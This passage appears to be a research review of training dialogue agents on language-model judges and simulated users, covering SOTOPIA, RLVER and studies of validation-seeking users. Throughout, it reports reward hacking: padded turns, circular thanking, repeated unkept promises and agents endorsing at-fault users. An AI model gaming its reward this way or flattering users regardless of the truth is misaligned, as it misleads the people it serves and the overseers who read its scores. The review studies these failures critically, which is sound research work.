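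The change of judges is less reassuring, because the full method's advantage over the goal reward was 0.56 to 0.90 points in the five judges' scores but only 0.09 in people's. The judges agreed with one another better than any of them agreed with people, as we would expect if they shared a bias. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), which also trains agents on SOTOPIA, acknowledges that averaging several judges reduces variance but does not remove shared biases. Averaging would help with random noise, such as the different scores that *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* reports for nearly identical dialogues.

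A similar problem affects the claim that the trained model surpassed GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 and GPT-4o scored 6.97. Yu and colleagues argue that pure imitation could not have produced this lead, and they may be right that the reward taught the model something new. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and a lead of 0.20 points is small compared with the gaps in the table. In the earlier study, the judge rated Mistral almost as high as its teacher, but people still rated it well below.

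### How firm is the 0.09?

The human result is also uncertain. In *SOTOPIA-π*, the human gain of 1.40 points had a standard error of about 0.68, calculated from the reported test statistic. If the ratings in the later study varied as much, the 95% interval around its human gain of 0.09 points would run from roughly −1.4 to +1.6. That range would include both the full 0.60-point improvement and a decline, so the small average gain could be due to chance.

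The judge and the people may not have scored the same conversations either. The judge's three averages are identical to those Yu and colleagues report for the full hard test, which uses ten pairs of characters per task. People rated two pairs. In the earlier study, switching between the small and the large set changed the judge's average for the untrained model by 0.59 points, so sampling alone could explain much of the difference between 0.60 and 0.09.

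The 0.60 advantage in the judge's scores is also fragile. The agent scored 7.81 when the three dimensions had equal weight, but only 7.05 to 7.41 when one of them had double weight, so its advantage over the goal reward was then between −0.16 and +0.20. Equal weights may be better, but one successful training run could produce the same pattern. Several runs with each weighting, and human ratings of all of them, would show which explanation is right.

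### Why correlation can rise while the gap grows

The correlation rose from 0.674 to 0.866 even as the gap grew. Both can happen because Pearson correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Suppose people give four conversations 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the judge gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge scores every conversation two points higher than people do.

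*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) compares two model judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, rather than a judge and people. Their scores, averaged for each agent configuration, correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. Gemini was still more generous on one measure and 0.134 points stricter on another, which was scored from 1 to 5.

A correlation within one agent's conversations shows how well the judge can tell that agent's better conversations from its worse ones. Comparing two agents depends on the level as well, because

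judge's gain = human gain + growth in the gap

In the step to the full method, the judge's scores rise by 0.60 points and people's ratings by 0.09, a difference of 0.51. The judge could rank both agents' conversations perfectly and still give one agent half a point too much.

A bonus for a new way of talking can therefore steer the policy while some of the candidates that GRPO compares still use the old way. Once nearly all the agent's conversations follow the new way, the bonus no longer lowers the correlation.

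Correlation also depends on how varied the conversations are, because a mix of clear successes and clear failures is easier to rank than a set of middling attempts. In *SOTOPIA-π*, the correlation on goal completion fell instead, from 0.76 for untrained Mistral to 0.58 for the best model, while the gap grew. With 28 conversations per agent, both trends are uncertain. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.40 to 0.84 for the later study's correlation of 0.674 and 0.73 to 0.94 for its correlation of 0.866.

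### Would a newer judge close the gap?

Both studies used judges that are now old, and recent comparisons of judges with people have had mixed results. *Sentipolis* (2026), a social simulation with emotional agents, had linguists rate a sample using the judge's rubric. Agreement was 0.825 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though the judge's scores on one dimension clustered near the top.

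*SocialArena* (2026) found much less agreement on questions of social intelligence. Four judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the same label as a panel of experts 43% to 45% of the time. A single human annotator did so 84% of the time.

The task probably explains some of this. In *SocialGym* (2026), agents played games with definite winners, and Qwen3.8-27B scored the transcripts on the seven SOTOPIA dimensions. In the competitive games, the player with the higher reward also got the higher judge score in 92.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But the transcripts included the outcome, so the judge could read who had won. In a reconciliation between friends, the judge has to infer success from the conversation, so the wording can influence the score more. None of these figures compares an agent before and after training on the judge's scores, so they can't replace the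 two SOTOPIA studies.

Even a well-measured gap between the judge's scores and people's wouldn't show that style caused it. The judge may give credit for an agreement that gains the agent little, miss a contradiction, or use the upper end of the scale more freely than people do. The agent trained with the full method also wrote longer turns, but the scores don't show that length caused the extra points. In *SOTOPIA-π*, people found the trained agent much more natural than the untrained one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training mainly taught it empty phrases.

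### When rewarding friendliness raises the goal score

In the reward comparison, an agent rewarded only for improving the relationship scored 7.24 on goal completion, and one rewarded only for reaching its goal scored 7.21. Yu and colleagues suggest that attending to the relationship keeps a conversation flowing, which helps the agent reach its goal.

That is plausible. In one of the paper's examples, the fully trained agent plays Naomi, who wants Sophia to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. Naomi acknowledges how good the blanket feels, says she can stay close to the fire, and then proposes sharing. People persuade each other this way, and Sophia may share the blanket because Naomi was kind about it.

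The alternative is a halo effect, in which a good impression on one dimension raises the ratings on others. If Naomi sounds warm, the judge might give her a higher goal score for the same share of the blanket. The SOTOPIA judge rates all seven dimensions together, which may make this worse. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can change for the same response, depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time.

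Two scores that rise together don't prove a halo, however, because good conversations may be both friendly and successful. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that raw correlations between a judge's ratings of different essay traits mostly reflect real differences in ability. After a statistical adjustment to isolate the halo, the remaining correlation averaged 0.264 across twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The average was about as high as in the human group with the stronger halo, so human ratings have this problem too.

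The judge gave the relationship-trained agent 0.59 for financial and material benefit, barely above the imitation-only model's 0.56 and well below the goal-trained agent's 0.91. Friendliness apparently didn't get the agent better material terms. But a halo effect that raised every rating should have raised this one too, and many SOTOPIA goals have nothing to do with money.

The two rewards also overlapped. GPT-4o's instructions for assigning goal rewards were to give an utterance less credit if the partner's reply was neutral or negative. A pleasant remark that drew a pleasant reply could therefore earn goal credit even if the partner conceded nothing. The goal reward may have partly rewarded friendliness, which would help explain why the two agents scored almost the same.

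Several experiments could separate real benefit from a halo:

- Have the judge rate goal completion alone, without the other six dimensions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements for each criterion for this reason. If the friendly agent's advantage shrinks, some of it came from rating everything together. A halo could still survive, because the judge would still read the friendly wording.
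- Replace each conversation with a neutral record of what both sides wanted and what they agreed, then rate the goals from the record. A real benefit should remain, while a halo from the wording should disappear.
- Test the friendly agent on tasks where a program can check the agreement, like the neighbours' fence in the work of Kang and colleagues.
- Let the agent talk to people. Its partner in these tests was another copy of Qwen, trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, and a remark that wins over such a partner may do little for someone who wants to keep the blanket.

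## Do the conversations become longer, politer and more formulaic?

A friendlier conversation can score higher without being better, so researchers need to examine the text itself. They have counted the words trained agents use, but most of the evidence on politeness, repetition and easy agreement consists of example dialogues and researchers' remarks about problems they ran into.

### Length

Yu and colleagues counted words and turns for four of their agents to check for terse, formulaic replies that cut conversations short, rather than for padding. Agents trained on social tasks often collapse into such replies.

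| Training | Words per utterance | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.17 | 14.44 |
| *SOTOPIA-π* recipe | 35.50 | 10.81 |
| Goal reward only | 51.83 | 19.41 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 76.53 | 19.59 |

Agents trained with the full method used about twice as many words per utterance as those trained by imitation alone. If the averages cover both speakers, a typical dialogue grew from about 540 words to about 1,500. Human players averaged 16.8 words per turn on SOTOPIA's hard tasks.

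Yu and colleagues interpret the higher numbers as signs of sustained interaction and richer contributions. The counts rule out a collapse into short replies, but padding also adds words, and two agents that kept thanking each other until time ran out would also score well on both measures.

The number of turns is just as ambiguous. Conversations with both agents trained by reinforcement learning averaged within 0.6 turns of SOTOPIA's usual limit of 20, so nearly all of them must have run to the cut-off or close to it. That could be persistence in a hard negotiation, but a character can also leave once it has achieved its goal, and these agents seem to have stopped doing so.

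Some of the extra words probably carried information. On the hard tasks, the judge's average score for knowledge rose from 3.37 after imitation to 5.53 with the full method, while the score for keeping secrets fell from 0 to −0.26. Leaked secrets are also information, though unwelcome. The reward also encouraged the agent to write more, even if the judge had no preference for length, because it averaged three dimensions. An utterance that makes an offer, asks a question and says something kind can do well on all three. This doesn't explain why the agent trained on the goal reward alone still used 39% more words per utterance than the imitation-only agent.

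Longer text didn't always score higher. The *SOTOPIA-π* recipe produced the shortest dialogues, yet its goal score was slightly higher than that of imitation alone on the hard tasks, though lower on all 90 tasks (7.36 against 7.80). The change from the goal reward to the full method looks more like padding, because utterances grew by 48% and the judge's score rose while human ratings barely moved, but the human sample was too small to confirm this.

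SOTOPIA checks for excess politeness and needless repetition as part of its believability score. That score was 9.01 for both imitation alone and the full method, although the utterances had doubled in length. Across all the rewards and weightings that Yu and colleagues tried, the average on the hard tasks stayed between 8.78 and 9.01. Because the score hardly differs between the worst agent and the best, it gives little protection against padding, even if researchers add it to the reward.

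### Compromise, empathy and promises

Jiang and colleagues train a Qwen2.5-7B model by self-play. The model plays both characters, and its reward is GPT-5's scores at the end of the conversation. It first learns by imitation, then takes over SOTOPIA conversations after zero to two opening rounds and continues them for up to five turns per character. Both characters speak at once in each round, so neither sees the other's message for that round before speaking.

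The characters often want opposite things, so their scores can't both keep rising in self-play. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the trained model and the agent of Yu and colleagues in 100 conversations each with the original Qwen model, and GPT-5-Chat scored the results. The trained model did moderately but consistently better on the dimensions used in training. It gained more on five measures not used in training, most notably compromise seeking, but also persuasion, strategic commitment, expressions of empathy and the search for mutual benefit.

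These five measures provide some evidence about style, because they mostly score whether a behaviour is present. Strategic commitment, for example, means using promises to win cooperation now, and no one checks whether the character keeps them. GPT-5-Chat evidently found more compromise, empathy and promising in the trained model's conversations. The rival agent had learned from GPT-4o's ratings rather than a GPT-5 model's, so the comparison may have favoured the new model.

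In one published example, Alex wants fried chicken for dinner, and Sam is trying to eat more healthily. Alex proposes fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar with Sam tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues explain that such an offer achieves Alex's immediate goal while preserving the relationship and raising Sam's partial goal score.

Invented scores show how that partial credit could matter. Suppose the reward is just goal completion plus relationship.

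| How the conversation ends | Alex's reward | Sam's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sam refuses | 1 − 1 = 0 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Sam agrees, and the judge ignores the promise | 9 + 2 = 11 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Sam agrees, and the judge gives credit for the promised salad | 9 + 2 = 11 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

If the judge ignores the promise, the model learns to refuse when it plays Sam, but if the judge gives credit for it, agreeing becomes the better choice. The same model plays both characters, so it can learn to make such promises as Alex and accept them as Sam. Alex loses nothing by promising, because the episode ends before tomorrow and no reward depends on what happens then.

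Whether the agent is pleasing the judge here is open to interpretation. Jiang and colleagues see the offer as collaboration that emerged under competing goals, and friends do take turns choosing dinner. Sam deserves the partial credit if Alex would keep the promise, and continuing the episode into the next day would help show whether Alex does.

Other examples contain similar assurances. Noah worries that an unconventional flower arrangement will collapse in the wind at a wedding. Ava replies that, as an architect, she can certainly plan a way to keep it standing, but she doesn't say how. By contrast, Sophia, who wanted $2.00 a pound for her apples, offers them at $1.80 to a buyer who wanted to pay $1.50. She makes that concession during the conversation, although the delivery she promises with it would come later. Jiang and colleagues chose these utterances to illustrate social skills and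 don't show what the untrained model said in the same scenes, so we can't tell from them how much training changed the wording.

### When the text breaks down

Jiang and colleagues found that training also frequently produced stylistic failures, such as repeating the game's instructions or mixing several languages. A single reward at the end of the conversation helps these failures persist, because a poor turn still gets credit if the conversation ends well. They used a decay factor of 0.9 per turn. If that factor discounts the final reward once for each turn, a bad turn four turns before the end still receives about 66% of it.

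Jiang and colleagues added a filter to prevent this. GPT-5 checks whether each utterance sounds natural, shows at least some reasoning, has the right format and avoids the common kinds of breakdown. An utterance that fails gets a turn-level reward of zero, even if the conversation ends well. They also start from a model that has already learned to imitate good conversations, and they stop training when a large share of turns fail the filter or when the policy's entropy keeps rising. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many possible words, so a steady rise means that its choices are becoming more random. They report that without these measures, training easily fails because of severe reward hacking.

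The filter is probably better at catching broken text than flattery, because a courteous turn that restates the other person's point can sound natural, have the right format and contain some reasoning. The finished agent's conversations can't show how far its language would have drifted without the filter.

Some of the breakdown had causes other than a judge's preferences. Jiang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The winning side received a reward of 1 and the losing side 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. GPT-5 filtered the utterances but did not supply the final reward. The researchers say misplaced credit is a worse problem in such games because one team always wins, however badly everyone talks. They also found that models that are too small often repeat the instructions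 or other players' words. Garbled or copied text is therefore weak evidence that a judge overrates something.

### Thanking in circles

The clearest example of formulaic language comes from *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*. Its agent first writes a short strategy for the turn and then the utterance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplies the training scores. To discourage repetition, the researchers multiply each utterance's reward by

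1 − ROUGE-2(this utterance, the speaker's previous utterance)

ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. An exact repeat scores 1 and therefore gets no reward.

The researchers also trained a version without this factor and published dialogues from both. In one scene, two colleagues, Naomi and Donovan, plan a team event. Without the factor, each repeats one short speech word for word from turn 14 until the dialogue ends at turn 19. Naomi says she is looking forward to the meeting and thanks Donovan for his collaboration. Donovan says he is glad that she is as enthusiastic as he is and thanks her for her partnership.

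GPT-4o, which did the final evaluation, gave the agent nearly the same average goal score with the factor (7.63) as without it (7.59). Removing the factor lowered the relationship score only from 3.40 to 3.37, but it lowered the average of all seven dimensions from 3.69 to 3.53. That is a total loss of about 1.12 points, of which goal completion and relationship account for only 0.07. Someone who looked only at the goal score would have seen little reason to keep the factor.

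With the factor, which only requires them to say the same things in new words, Naomi and Donovan stop repeating whole speeches but still thank each other. Of the last 12 turns in each printed dialogue, 11 contain thanks without the factor and 10 with it. They also keep talking after the plan is more or less complete. In turn 11 Donovan says he will send out a poll that day, in turn 16 Naomi says she will send it soon, and in turn 18 she says she will send it right away.

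It doesn't always achieve even that. In a dialogue from the fully trained agent, Finnegan, a painter, tells Isabella "I'm glad my art can bring you some peace" in three of his turns in a row. Two of these turns share 13 word pairs, out of 45 in one and 44 in the other, so

ROUGE-2 = 2 × 13 / (45 + 44) ≈ 0.29

and the second turn keeps about 71% of its reward. A stock sentence costs little if the rest of the turn is new. The comparison also covers only the speaker's own previous turn, so a phrase that returns every other turn escapes it altogether.

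The reward may have encouraged the thanks in the first place. For each turn, the training judge gives goal scores to eight candidate utterances. If the scores vary enough, the candidates are rewarded for progress towards the goal, and otherwise for following the strategy. The best threshold was a variance of 0.3. Once a plan is settled, the candidates might all score 9 or 10, and the variance of eight such scores can't exceed about 0.29. From then on, the candidates would be rewarded for following the strategy. In one published example, the strategy is to express gratitude, confirm the next steps and stay optimistic, and the utterance ends by thanking the partner for their support. This explanation follows from the formulas, but nobody has tested it.

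Another variant let the agent label each turn as goal-oriented or social, with social covering greetings, thanks and apologies. Social turns earned a reward for following the strategy instead of the reward for progress. After about 50 training steps, the agent was labelling every turn as social. The researchers suspect that the rewards' different scales caused this, which is plausible because the progress reward ran from 0 to 1 and the strategy reward from 1 to 5. The agent's goal score on the hard tasks ended at 7.05, slightly below the 7.11 from imitation alone. But the labels don't show how many more thanks or apologies the agent wrote.

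The agents can also repeat a promise without keeping it. In another scene, Rafael wants to compare family records with Oliver, who may be a distant relative and is worried about his privacy. In the version trained without the reward for following the strategy, Rafael says in turns 8, 10 and 12 that he will send the details later that day. By turn 14 he promises them within the next few days, and Oliver keeps thanking him for his respectful approach. With the reward, Rafael is more specific about what he will send, but in turn 14 he is still describing an email he hasn't sent.

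Three linguistics students compared responses in 50 contexts from the hard tasks and preferred the fully trained agent's to those of models trained on the two stages one after the other. However, they were judging single responses, where one thank-you looks normal. The habit becomes obvious only over a whole conversation.

### Polite padding in related training

The report that comes closest to the suspected drift is *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), in which models learned to continue human conversations under a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The models discovered several ways to raise its score:

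- very long responses
- needless confirmation of details from the conversation
- superfluous clarifying questions
- several possible replies in one response, with the alternatives in parentheses
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns

One model answered without reasoning first and wrote an implausibly long monologue full of side issues. Another reasoned first and produced an overly accommodating reply, with repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Better filters prevented some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones.

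All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that the researchers had not used for training. This suggests the models were exploiting weaknesses of the small judge and not just learning what any reader would like. The researchers describe the habits but don't count them, so it is unclear whether excessive politeness affected most replies or only a few.

Padding can also take forms that are harder to recognise than a string of thanks and that a count of "thank you" would miss. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studies emotional-support replies whose reward comes from a preference reward model, a network trained to predict which of two replies will be preferred. The method adds new penalties during training for caring but long-winded habits. One penalty, added at step 117, is for restating the other person's message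 in dense, clinical language. Another is for lecturing on how a technique works before suggesting that the person try it. A third is for repeatedly reassuring the person that they needn't do it perfectly.

In *PEER* (2025), another study of emotional support, the model gave better support after reinforcement learning, but its responses also became more repetitive in the later stages. The researchers link this to entropy collapse, in which a policy concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer responses. They reduced the reward for responses that resembled either the conversation so far or the other candidates, with an allowance for short greetings and goodbyes. Korbak and colleagues showed that a policy can collapse in this way even under a perfect reward, so the repetition in *PEER*, like Naomi and Donovan's loop, doesn't prove that the judge gave repetitive responses higher scores.

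### The missing counts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides a good before-and-after count for one word, though it did not use a language-model judge. Its reward model predicted whether users would respond to a chatbot's message with a "love" reaction. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original model to 2% after moderate training and 2.8% after aggressive training. Both trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies.

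According to the study, this happened because users generally sent love reactions as a conversation was ending. In the training data, a message with "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said "bye" in every turn. Human reactions can therefore cause the same kind of drift as a judge's ratings, though here the model closed conversations early, while the agents of Yu and colleagues talked almost until the turn limit. Even at 2.8%, only about one message in 36 contained the word, so someone reading a handful of sample dialogues could easily have missed the change.

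In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models routinely gave up contested positions after limited resistance. They attribute this to ordinary assistant training, which favours agreeableness. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on bargaining and scheduling tasks in which the environment computes the reward. The share of the buyer's opening offers that were below its target price rose from 3% before training to 78% afterwards.

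A reward from the environment made one agent bargain harder, while training on GPT-5's scores increased compromise seeking the most. We would expect this difference if judges overrate easy agreement. But the two studies used different models, tasks and measures, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately included the relationship in their reward. An agent rewarded for the relationship should sometimes concede more than one rewarded only for a low price.

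Training on a language model's scores could plausibly make a dialogue agent more polite, but no published study seems to have counted thanks, praise, hedges or promises in the same agent before and after such training. These counts wouldn't be hard to make, since Yu and colleagues have released their fully trained agent and the GPT-4o conversations it first learned to imitate.

More polite conversations are not necessarily worse. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) gave people and language models the same social situations and compared what they wrote. The models used politeness strategies differently from people, but human evaluators preferred the models' responses. To judge whether conversations had got worse, researchers would therefore need human ratings of them as well as a count of polite phrases.

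## What happens when the simulated partner also gives the score?

Some researchers who train agents for emotional support use one language model as both the simulated user and the judge. The model plays a person with a problem, talks to the agent and reports how that person feels, and those reported feelings become the agent's reward.

This resembles the translation game, where the speaker's reward depended on what the listener could do with its message. But the simulated user is frozen. Although its mood changes within a conversation, it starts each one with the same habits, so it and the agent can't develop a private code together. The agent can still learn this user's peculiarities, as speakers did with Lazaridou and colleagues' frozen listener.

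### How RLVER turns a mood into a reward

*RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on scores given by the simulated users it talked to. Those users come from SAGE, a test that *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced to measure how well models support people.

Each user has a persona (age, job, hobbies, way of speaking), a story about what went wrong, and a hidden intention, such as wanting to hear that they were not at fault. The story comes with rules, written before the conversation starts, for the kinds of reply that will lift or lower this user's mood. After every reply from the agent, the model DeepSeek-V3 does two things as the user:

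1. It reasons about what the agent meant, whether that fits the hidden intention and how the user would feel. It ends with a number from −10 to +10, which the program adds to an emotion score between 0 and 100.
2. It writes the user's next message in keeping with the new mood, without giving the hidden intention away.

A user whose emotion score reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye. The conversation also ends if the score falls to zero or the turns run out. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a user who ends at 70 gives the agent 0.7. No single reply can add more than 10 points, so the agent would need at least five replies to bring a user from 50 to 100, and it has few turns to recover the points it loses when a reply annoys the user.

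Wang, Ma and colleagues wrote 500 training scenarios and 100 test scenarios, covering eight hidden user intentions. Some users want advice or a critical analysis, while others want a listener, praise or agreement that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained agents with PPO and with GRPO. Some agents had to write out their thoughts before each reply, and others answered directly. The researchers instructed every agent to improve a friend's mood or grow closer to the friend.

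| Agent | Emotional support score | Users who reached 100 | Users who ended below 10 | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thoughts first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thoughts first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted only | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

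The best trained agent scored nearly as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro on emotional support but 21 points lower on everyday chat, which it was not trained on. Its maths score barely changed (77.8 before training, 76.6 after). DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so even the chat scores don't come from an independent evaluator.

### More praise and empathy, little advice

DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the strategies in the agents' replies. Praise and deep empathy became much more common during training. For the best agent, the frequency of deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 on the researchers' measure. Advice stayed rare, at less than 1.1, but the best agent's advice began to improve users' moods instead of worsening them. On another scale, from −5 for solutions to +5 for empathy, every agent started below −3, and the best one reached +4.08. Its replies changed from bullet points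 to free-flowing text.

Much of this could be real improvement. Only 58 of the 500 training users had advice as their hidden intention, and someone who wants a listener has good reason to dislike a bulleted plan. The behavior of the agents that answered directly looks more like the suspected drift. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that these agents tended to settle into safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", but don't count how often.

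The researchers argue that their reward resists reward hacking. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, but this score comes with written reasons tied to a persona, so people can inspect it. Users with many different wishes are also harder to please with a single trick. The agents did not simply write more, either. The best one was at first more concise than its direct-reply counterpart, and its replies lengthened only after its emotion scores were already higher.

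Given the evidence on length, padding probably doesn't explain the early gains, but other shortcuts could, such as praise, which did increase. Written reasons help people notice a bad score but don't make it correct. Despite the word "verifiable" in the name, there is no correct answer to check the score against, because the person whose feelings it reports is made up. The argument from variety works only if the agent can find out what each user wants, and these users have instructions not to reveal it.

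Zhang, Ma and colleagues checked the emotion score against the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a counselling relationship, and found a correlation of 0.82. But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire, using the thoughts it had written as the simulated user. The correlation therefore shows that the simulator is consistent, but not whether people would feel the same.

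### Harder users

Wang, Ma and colleagues also built a more demanding simulated user that reveals less about itself. They counted a strategy as accepted if it improved the user's mood, which happened 52.4% of the time with the ordinary user and 33.1% with the demanding one. The demanding user required the agent to address its actual goal, while the ordinary user often responded well to general encouragement that didn't.

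The PPO agents did worse when trained with a stricter user, even in tests with demanding users, although we might expect a stricter user to train a better agent.

| Agent and training partner | Score with ordinary users | Score with demanding users |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first, ordinary user | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Thoughts first, demanding user | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Direct replies, ordinary user | 61.7 | 47.7 |
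| Direct replies, demanding user | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a reserved, strict user gives a weak agent too little feedback to learn from. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that training can reinforce only what the agent already produces and the judge already rewards. With the strict user, the agent that wrote its thoughts before replying still improved in empathy and insight but became worse at working out solutions, perhaps because most conversations never reached the point of giving advice. Wang, Ma and colleagues didn't measure whether the strict user also reduced generic reassurance.

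*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained agents with simulated users who manipulate, escalate or press for unconditional validation. Across 480 dialogues in eight conditions, the best agent scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. The trained agent was better at improving the user's mood, but the two did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well they tracked the user's emotional state (p = 0.65). S K and colleagues limit this conclusion to one family of simulators, and they didn't test whether the agent would tell users when they were in the wrong.

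### Users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

About a quarter of RLVER's training users (24.6%) privately want validation. That figure matches the combined total of 66 users who want agreement that they weren't at fault and 57 who want praise for what they did. An agent could please these users by endorsing them while staying candid with the rest, or it could become more likely to endorse everyone. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens.

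To find out which happens, the researchers varied only the share of validation-seekers, setting it to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 100 steps and a light KL penalty. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B played the users. They ran the 12% condition once and each of the others three times with different random seeds, for ten runs in all.

The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had found half of the posters at fault. The agent replied once to each post. In some conditions, the poster also asked for reassurance or for honesty. One honesty request read "Please be honest with me: if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly".

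Two judge models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled a reply as an endorsement if it told posters they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two human annotators who didn't know the hypothesis labelled 150 of the replies. They agreed on 132 (88%), with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On those 132 replies, the judges matched the annotators on whether a reply was an endorsement 97% and 96% of the time. Of 52 warm replies that named a fault, the judges labelled only 7 as endorsements, so the label wasn't simply measuring warmth.

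The model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault before training, and 34% to 36% after training without validation-seekers. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix, endorsement rose by 3.1 points with Qwen3.6 as the judge and 4.4 points with Gemma-4. Qwen3.6 had also played the users, so it's reassuring that the effect was larger with Gemma-4, an unrelated judge.

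Asking for honesty hardly helped. Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 12.7 points when they made no request and by 11.1 points when they asked for honesty, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The request had barely affected the untrained model either, so training didn't remove an existing protection.

Results varied a great deal between runs. With 24.6% validation-seekers, endorsement of posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty rose by 13.4 points with one seed and 6.4 with another. With 50%, it rose by 10.6 and 20.9 points. Comparing a single run of each mix could therefore have wrongly suggested that more validation-seekers led to a smaller rise. For Llama-3.1-8B, endorsement rose by 18 to 22 points with 50% validation-seekers, but it also rose by 6 points in one run without any, so the mix doesn't explain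 all of the increase.

### A lower bar, with the same eyesight

The agent might have endorsed more people because it could no longer recognise who was at fault. Zhang, Xie and colleagues checked this with signal-detection theory. Let H be the share of faultless posters whom the agent endorses and F the share of posters at fault whom it endorses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

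discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × ( z(H) + z(F) )

A higher d′ means that the agent better separates faultless posters from those at fault, and a lower c means that it endorses more readily. The untrained model endorsed 61% of the faultless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. In the trend across runs, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowers c by 0.46 and raises d′ by 0.12. With these changes, an agent starting from the untrained model's values would endorse about 79% of the faultless posters and 50% of those at fault.

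So the trained agent still treated the two groups differently, but it supported both more readily than the untrained model did. The extra support was deserved only when the poster was not at fault. The forum's readers decided who was at fault, and their verdicts are opinions, but the change from the untrained model doesn't depend on every verdict being right.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a minority of users can move the bar for everyone. Suppose all the users are at fault and end the conversation in these moods:

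| Reply | Validation-seeker's mood | Other user's mood |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the user | 90 | 70 |
| Names the fault | 40 | 75 |

Most users slightly prefer to hear the truth, scoring the agent 75 for naming the fault and 70 for endorsing them. Validation-seekers strongly prefer endorsement, scoring it 90 against 40 for naming the fault. If validation-seekers make up a share s of users, endorsing everyone averages 70 + 20s and naming the fault averages 75 − 35s. Endorsing scores higher once s passes about 9%. At 24.6%, it averages about 75 points against 66.

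If the agent could tell which users wanted validation, it could score about 79 by endorsing them and being candid with everyone else. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested this by telling the agent each user's goal during training. The agent then endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed other posters who were at fault 5 to 31 points less often than the untrained model did, depending on the seed (Qwen3.6's labels). This isn't a remedy, because real users seldom say that they want reassurance more than the truth.

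The users' goals were hidden from the agent, and a user's opening message predicted the goal with only 63% accuracy, where 50% is chance. The agent also rarely tried challenging anyone, so training had few chances to reinforce it. During training, endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%. When the agent can't tell users apart, it learns one policy for the whole mixture, so variety among users didn't prevent reward hacking as intended.

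### Would a separate judge have prevented it?

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also replaced the user's emotion score with a Qwen3.6 judge's rating of the whole dialogue from 1 to 10. The judge saw neither the user's profile nor the emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. For posters at fault who asked for honesty, increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% still raised endorsement by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion reward.

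Without validation-seekers, training on the judge's rating did not change the level of endorsement, so the judge didn't inherently favour agreement. The preference probably came from the conversation, which showed the judge how pleased the user sounded. The judge's ratings correlated with the hidden emotion scores at 0.76. Other projects keep the simulated partner and the judge separate. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a separate judge to score each supportive turn. Separating the roles may not be enough if the judge treats a happy user as a sign of good support. A SOTOPIA judge that sees one character readily accept another's promise could make the same inference.

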